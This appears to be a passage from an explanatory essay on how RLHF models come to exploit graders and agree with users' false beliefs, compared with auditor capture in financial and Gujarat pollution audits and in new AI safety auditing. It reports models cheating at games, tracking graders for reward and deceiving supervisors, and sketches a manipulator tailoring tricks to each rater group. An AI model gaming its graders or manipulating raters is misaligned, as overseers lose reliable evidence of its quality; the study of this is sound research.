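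The 33 points also suggest that a model can be quite responsive to graders without any special training to exploit them. But a model can exploit a reward without seeking it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat by a narrow rule, such as always skipping difficult tests, without ever considering how anyone will score it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on many small shortcuts teaches a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and to aim at the evaluator. The growing gap in o3 fits this idea, though it comes from a single training run and from checkpoints from before safety training. Similar signs have appeared in two of Anthropic's 2026 models, according to company reports cited by Højmark and colleagues. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable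 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, which sometimes affected its behavior.

### From seeking approval to manipulation

The grader gap doesn't show why a model wants to satisfy its grader, because a fitness-seeker and a schemer would both switch sides when the grader's preferences changed. Redwood Research proposes telling them apart with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. The next table shows how each kind of model should respond if it has so far been agreeing with users' false beliefs.

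| What the model comes to believe | Bundle of habits | Seeks reward for its own sake | Seeks reward to serve a later goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater likes corrections | Keeps agreeing | Starts correcting | Starts correcting |
| Any answer will win approval | Keeps agreeing | Has no reason to do either | Has no reason to do either, unless the later goal supplies one |
| It can set its own reward, and developers will see if it does | Has no particular reason to accept | Accepts | Declines, if accepting would get it replaced |

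The honest test works only if the model believes the offer, and it has good reason to suspect a trick. A real model may also have a mixture of these motives and give mixed results.

Researchers without access to a model's internals can instead use resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point to measure how much one of its actions affected what it did later. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking in closed frontier models* describes preliminary work that applied this method to GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, which sometimes cheated when playing chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. Resampling can show that a particular step contributed to the cheating, whatever reasons the model wrote down.

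None of these experiments shows a current model manipulating human raters to win their approval. The graders in Højmark and colleagues' documents were mostly automated, and writing code in the style a grader rewards doesn't bypass anyone's judgment. A model that breaks a promise to a supervisor because a grader rewards finished work comes closer, but it deceives the supervisor to win the grader's approval.

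A direct test would combine the experiment by Wen and colleagues with the one by Højmark and colleagues. One copy of a model would learn that its human raters check every quotation against the source, and another that they never do. Both would then argue for their answers to real people. If only the copy that expected no checking made up quotations, a habit of making things up couldn't explain the difference. But the mention of checking might simply have reminded the other copy to be accurate. To rule that out, further copies would need to learn that someone with no say over the score checks the quotations.

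## Whether correction works better against selection than against intent

A developer whose policy agrees with false beliefs out of habit can retrain it on better judgments. If the policy agrees because it wants approval, the same retraining may only teach it what the new judges like. So there is some reason to hope that capture by selection is the easier kind to undo. The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

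1. Selection can exploit only errors that raters already make.
2. Those errors are stable enough for someone to find them.
3. Fresh raters don't share them.
4. Developers who keep bringing in fresh raters, and keep retraining on their judgments, can therefore keep up.

For company audits, a second auditor who re-examines the accounts takes the place of the fresh rater.

### Errors that raters already make

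Shapira and colleagues traced the bias that RLHF amplifies back to the raters, which fits the first premise. But the premise is not literally true, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes that no rater would make, and a policy can exploit those too. This helps the optimist's case, since raters will reject the resulting answers on sight.

A more serious problem is that a rater who has never seen a long, technical defence of a false claim has made no past errors that would reveal a weakness for one. Training can build up to such an answer in stages, and the rater may then fall for it the first time. Developers can look for weaknesses in advance by writing deceptive answers and seeing which ones raters accept, but they will only test the tricks they think of. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, that selection exploits weaknesses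 raters have, including some that nobody has discovered.

### Whether the errors hold still

Correcting one error can make another more common. Suppose 90% of a base policy's answers are sound, 5% have fault A, 4% have fault B and 1% have fault C. Raters miss all three faults, and the reward model scores answers with A, B and C higher than sound answers by 3, 2 and 1 units, respectively. At β = 1, the ideal RLHF formula gives the first column of results below. The other columns assume that raters learn to spot a fault, and that answers with that fault then score the same as sound ones.

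| Kind of answer | No correction | Raters catch A | Raters catch A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 71% | 88% |
| Fault A | 45% | 4% | 5% |
| Fault B | 13% | 23% | 4% |
| Fault C | 1% | 2% | 3% |

A developer watching only fault B would think the first correction had backfired. Something similar happened in the booking experiment, where a model that could no longer learn to lie about a booking learned to talk users out of travelling. But in the table the total share of faulty answers falls from 60% to 29% and then to 12%, so correcting one fault after another is still worthwhile.

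This reply works only if the list of faults is fairly short, or if the later faults are much less rewarding than the early ones. Nobody knows whether either is true of a large model.

### Fresh raters with the same blind spot

Fresh raters help only if their errors differ from the old raters' errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a reason the errors might be similar. Many raters work for the same few contractors, on similar schedules, and some may read a lot of violent or distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain could make raters favour answers that offer instant, unconditional comfort. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the rating task or carry over from other work, such as content moderation.

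In their model, if a fraction f of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater more likely to choose the comforting answer by δ, the share of all judgments favouring that answer rises by fδ. Suppose raters would normally split evenly, a fifth of judgments come from strained raters, and δ is 15 percentage points. Raters overall then choose the comforting answer 53% of the time, which adds about 0.12 to the answer's reward. At β = 5, comforting answers would rise from 20% to 31% of answers.

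Hiring more raters under the same conditions leaves the three-point shift exactly where it was. It also adds less information than it seems to. When raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between the judgments of two people in the same group, the number of raters has to be divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

to find how many independent raters they are worth. With groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about 48. The standard error of a percentage based on 48 independent judgments is about seven points, so a developer who compared these raters with a rested group could easily miss a difference of three.

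Checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't reveal the problem. Two raters who each independently choose the wrong answer 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time, which looks like careful work. Testing the reward model on judgments held back from its training wouldn't help either if they came from the same raters, because predicting their bias would raise the model's score.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and little of it comes from people who compare AI answers. Their most direct prediction is that raters prefer comforting answers more as they see more distressing material, but testing it requires the contractors' or developers' records. Outsiders can test whether models offer more instant comfort on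 prompts about grief or loneliness than on neutral ones, but models could do that for many other reasons, including because their developers wanted them to.

Even if the hypothesis about strain is wrong, the argument implies that bringing in a new person is not enough to make a check "fresh". A new person with the same three minutes, the same instructions and no access to the source will probably miss what the last person missed, while an expert with an hour and the original documents might catch it.

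AI judges are another possible source of fresh judgments. Shapira and colleagues think their results support feedback from explicit rules or from other models, which needn't inherit raters' biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more worried that a model trained on biased judgments may pass the bias on when it judges another model's answers. An AI judge trained on the old raters' choices is therefore a poor check on those raters.

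### Whether correction can keep up

Even good raters have to find a fault before it becomes common. Suppose a fault appears in one answer in a thousand, its odds rise by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each round of training, and raters check 300 answers per round. If they always recognise the fault, there is a 96% chance that someone will have flagged it by the time it reaches 0.7% of answers.

If raters recognise the fault only one time in twenty, the chance of at least one flag is only 71% when the fault has reached 5% of answers. In that round, raters will have approved about fifteen faulty answers and flagged perhaps one. A developer who dismissed the one rater who flagged an answer as careless would throw away the only evidence of the fault. Whether correction keeps up therefore depends as much on how developers handle disagreement among raters as on how many fresh raters they hire.

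Correcting auditors is also difficult because the company may choose who does the correcting. If Birch could pick the firm that re-examined Carver's work, it might well pick one it found pleasant.

### What a manipulator can do about fresh raters

A manipulator can adapt to fresh raters before any retraining. Suppose there are three groups of raters, and each misses a different trick. A policy trained on the first group's approval uses the trick that group misses, and the other two groups reject its answers. A manipulator that can tell the groups apart uses a different trick on each, and all three approve. The developer would take the three approvals as strong evidence of quality, but they wouldn't show that the answers are good. The tests for intent that change a model's beliefs about its grader are therefore useful even to someone who cares only about good answers.

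To manipulate its raters, a model still needs information about them. Developers can hide who is judging, or whether anyone is judging at all. They can also keep old answers and have a different kind of rater judge them months later, since the model can't revise them. A model clever enough to expect this could always write for the stricter rater, which would make its answers good.

The difference between correcting selection and correcting intent also narrows once developers retrain the model on the new raters' judgments, because selection then starts to favour whatever those raters miss. This adaptation takes a round of training, whereas a deliberate manipulator can adapt within a conversation.

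### Easier to repair, harder to notice

In the invented market of a thousand companies, selection alone brought the lenient auditors' share to 75%. If a regulator assigned half the companies to each type of auditor by lottery, that share would fall to 50% at once, even if no auditor changed its standards. The remedies for ratings shopping that take away the issuer's choice of rating work in much the same way, and they don't require anyone to find out what the parties intended.

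Bribery is harder to correct with a lottery, because Alder can bribe whichever auditor is drawn. Birch has no such method, so if its directors were only avoiding unpleasant audits, a lottery would give them a strict auditor half the time and they would have to accept that auditor.

The repair has drawbacks, though. Strict firms that have shrunk to a quarter of the market would have to take on twice as many clients, and some may have closed. Auditors who became lenient after losing clients would still be lenient on the day of the lottery. The wrong rule can also protect the wrong relationships, as South Korea's may have done by forcing some companies to keep auditors who already suited them.

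Selection-only capture is harder to notice than bribery, and nobody can correct it until they notice it. Alder's bribe involves a payment and at least two people who know about it, one of whom may someday confess, but nobody at Birch or Carver has anything to confess. An inspector who compared Carver's standards with those of ten years ago would find no change. Complaints might even become rarer, because the auditors who used to object have lost the clients they objected to. Only someone who re-examined the accounts, or checked which auditors had gained clients, would see that anything was wrong.

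### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can repair an audit market comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, went on picking and paying their own auditors. The others had a new system:

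- A lottery decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, whereas honest errors would have scattered them on both sides of it.

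Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Most studies of auditing can't show this kind of improvement, because better opinions on a company's accounts don't prove that the company was run better.

The experiment changed several things at once, and most of them could have worked by changing auditors' incentives:

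| Change | Effect on which auditors plants have | Effect on an auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Plants can't choose or keep a lenient auditor | An auditor doesn't lose the work by reporting a violation |
| Flat fee from a central fund | None directly | The auditor doesn't depend on the plant's money, and can afford to do the job |
| Back-checks | None directly | A false reading is more likely to come to light |
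| Pay for accuracy | None directly | A true reading earns more |

As described earlier, a calculating auditor gives way when pR > qB. The lottery reduces p and the back-checks raise q. Either change alone might have been enough. A researcher could test this by giving some plants only the lottery, some only the back-checks, some both and some neither.

Even that wouldn't isolate selection, because the lottery both stops a plant from shopping for an auditor and removes its power to dismiss one who objects. To separate the two effects, some plants would have to get their first auditor by lottery but remain free to replace it later. Accuracy pay started later than the rest, but by then the auditors had a year's experience and the plants had had time to clean up, so comparing the two years doesn't show what the pay achieved.

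Some auditors in the experiment worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. An auditor with fixed standards would have treated both alike. Together with the readings just below the limit, this suggests that many auditors knew they were misreporting.

Correction in Gujarat therefore worked against something close to intent. This suggests that people who knowingly file false reports may stop when the rewards change, which is evidence against the idea that intent is always the harder problem. It is much weaker evidence about Carver, who would have approved the same accounts under either system until a back-check proved those approvals wrong.

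### A penalty for agreement

In training, developers can correct the reward instead of the raters. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making agreement with false beliefs more common than it was in the base policy. It subtracts a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

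Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example about muscle and fat, every agreeing answer scored 1 and every correction scored 0, so λ is exactly 1. The penalty cancels the advantage, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%.

The correction is the smallest in that the resulting policy differs as little as possible, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, from the one RLHF would have produced without it. Developers use the same measure for the drift penalty. The policy keeps anything else it learned from RLHF, such as clearer writing, as far as the limit on agreement allows.

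One weakness of the penalty is that it takes the same amount from every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change which kinds of agreement do best. In the earlier example, polite agreement began at 16% of answers and crude agreement at 4%. At β = 1, the penalty would hold the total at 20%, but polite agreement, the kind that raters miss, would rise to almost 20%. The policy would still pass the test of being no more sycophantic than before.

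To apply the penalty, developers need to know several things:

- **Which prompts contain a false belief.** Otherwise they would punish the policy for agreeing with people who are right. This is easy for a question about muscle and fat, and much harder for a disputed diagnosis.
- **Which answers agree with it.** Shapira and colleagues suggest another language model as judge, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the policy's internal activity. They warn that agreement can be implicit, or a matter of which facts an answer selects.
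- **How high the rewards run in each group.** The averages m₁ and m₀ depend heavily on rare answers with very high rewards.

A developer can get that last measurement badly wrong. In the earlier example, where one correction in a hundred scored 3, the rest scored 0 and agreeing answers scored 1, the right penalty is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3. But a developer who sampled 64 corrections would have a 53% chance of seeing none that scored 3, and at β = 2 would then set the penalty at 1, about five times too high.

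A separate penalty for every prompt would also require too much computation and might not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe a version with a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs, which limits agreement only on average. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has tested whether the smallest correction preserves more of what RLHF does well than a cruder penalty does.

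The agreement detector is itself an overseer, and training against it selects for agreement it fails to detect. A policy might learn never to say "you're right" but still mention only the evidence on the user's side. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Someone therefore has to keep checking the detector against judgments that come from neither the detector nor the original raters.

### Who chooses the auditors of AI companies

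AI companies are now getting auditors too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check the leading developers' claims about safety and security. Several contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they know the field and stand to benefit from its growth.

They describe existing arrangements that leave plenty of room for evaluator shopping. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate a private contract with each evaluator, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with the developer, which may put pressure on it to soften its findings. Selection could have the same effect even if no evaluator softened its findings, if developers invited back the evaluators they found easiest to work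 with.

Brundage and colleagues' proposals for independence include these:

- A lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company it audits, and should wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry.
- An audit firm should avoid depending on any one client for a material part of its income.
- The fee should not depend on the result.
- Standard contract terms should limit companies' ability to shop for a favourable auditor.
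- A public body, modelled on the PCAOB, should set standards and be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Limiting the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client is hard in an industry with so few companies. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm that worked equally for six AI companies, and for nobody else, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other kinds of client. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, which would make a lottery like Gujarat's hard to run for now.

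Most of these rules guard against an auditor who has a reason to favour the client. Carver could comply with the rules on shares and fees and still be lenient. Standard terms would stop a company from choosing the evaluator that accepted the narrowest contract, but not from choosing the most lenient one. The public body could do more about Carver if it re-examined finished audits as well as checking for conflicts of interest.

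Brundage and colleagues accept that a fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough, since the auditor may still hope for more work. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate estimates of risk, though mainly of the losses they would have to cover. Because there is so little evidence on how these alternatives perform, Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one, but they call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

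SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump's AI task force set the deadline in December, after the six companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

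So the companies will choose their own auditors. The Reuters story doesn't mention who will pay them or who can dismiss them. A company that hires an auditor would normally do both, unless the contract gives those powers to someone else. The rules for company accounts are much more specific:

| | Accounts of a US listed company | AI safety under the accord, as Reuters reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The board's audit committee | The company |
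| Who pays | The company, with the audit committee responsible | Not stated |
| Who can dismiss the auditor | The audit committee | Not stated |
| Whether the public learns of a dismissal | Yes, within four business days | Not stated |

The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. The committee could take charge of the auditor, as an audit committee does, but Reuters mentions only the review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. The summary of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" The article is an opinion piece about a loophole in the accord, written by the head of a firm that sells this kind of assurance.

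None of this means the auditors are captured. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and many of those audits are good. Selection also takes time, and in early December 2026 the deadline for hiring the first auditors had not passed. A company could still shop at the start by talking to several firms and hiring the one that seemed least demanding, but the agreement to hire an auditor is not evidence that any company has done this.

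Better evidence could come when the first contracts end. There would be good reason to suspect selection if the auditors who reported the most problems lost their clients more often than the others, and outside experts who repeated a sample of the audits found that the remaining auditors had missed a lot. To check for shopping at the start, the public would also need to know which firms each company had consulted but not hired. The SEC proposed a similar disclosure for company accounts in 1988, then dropped it.
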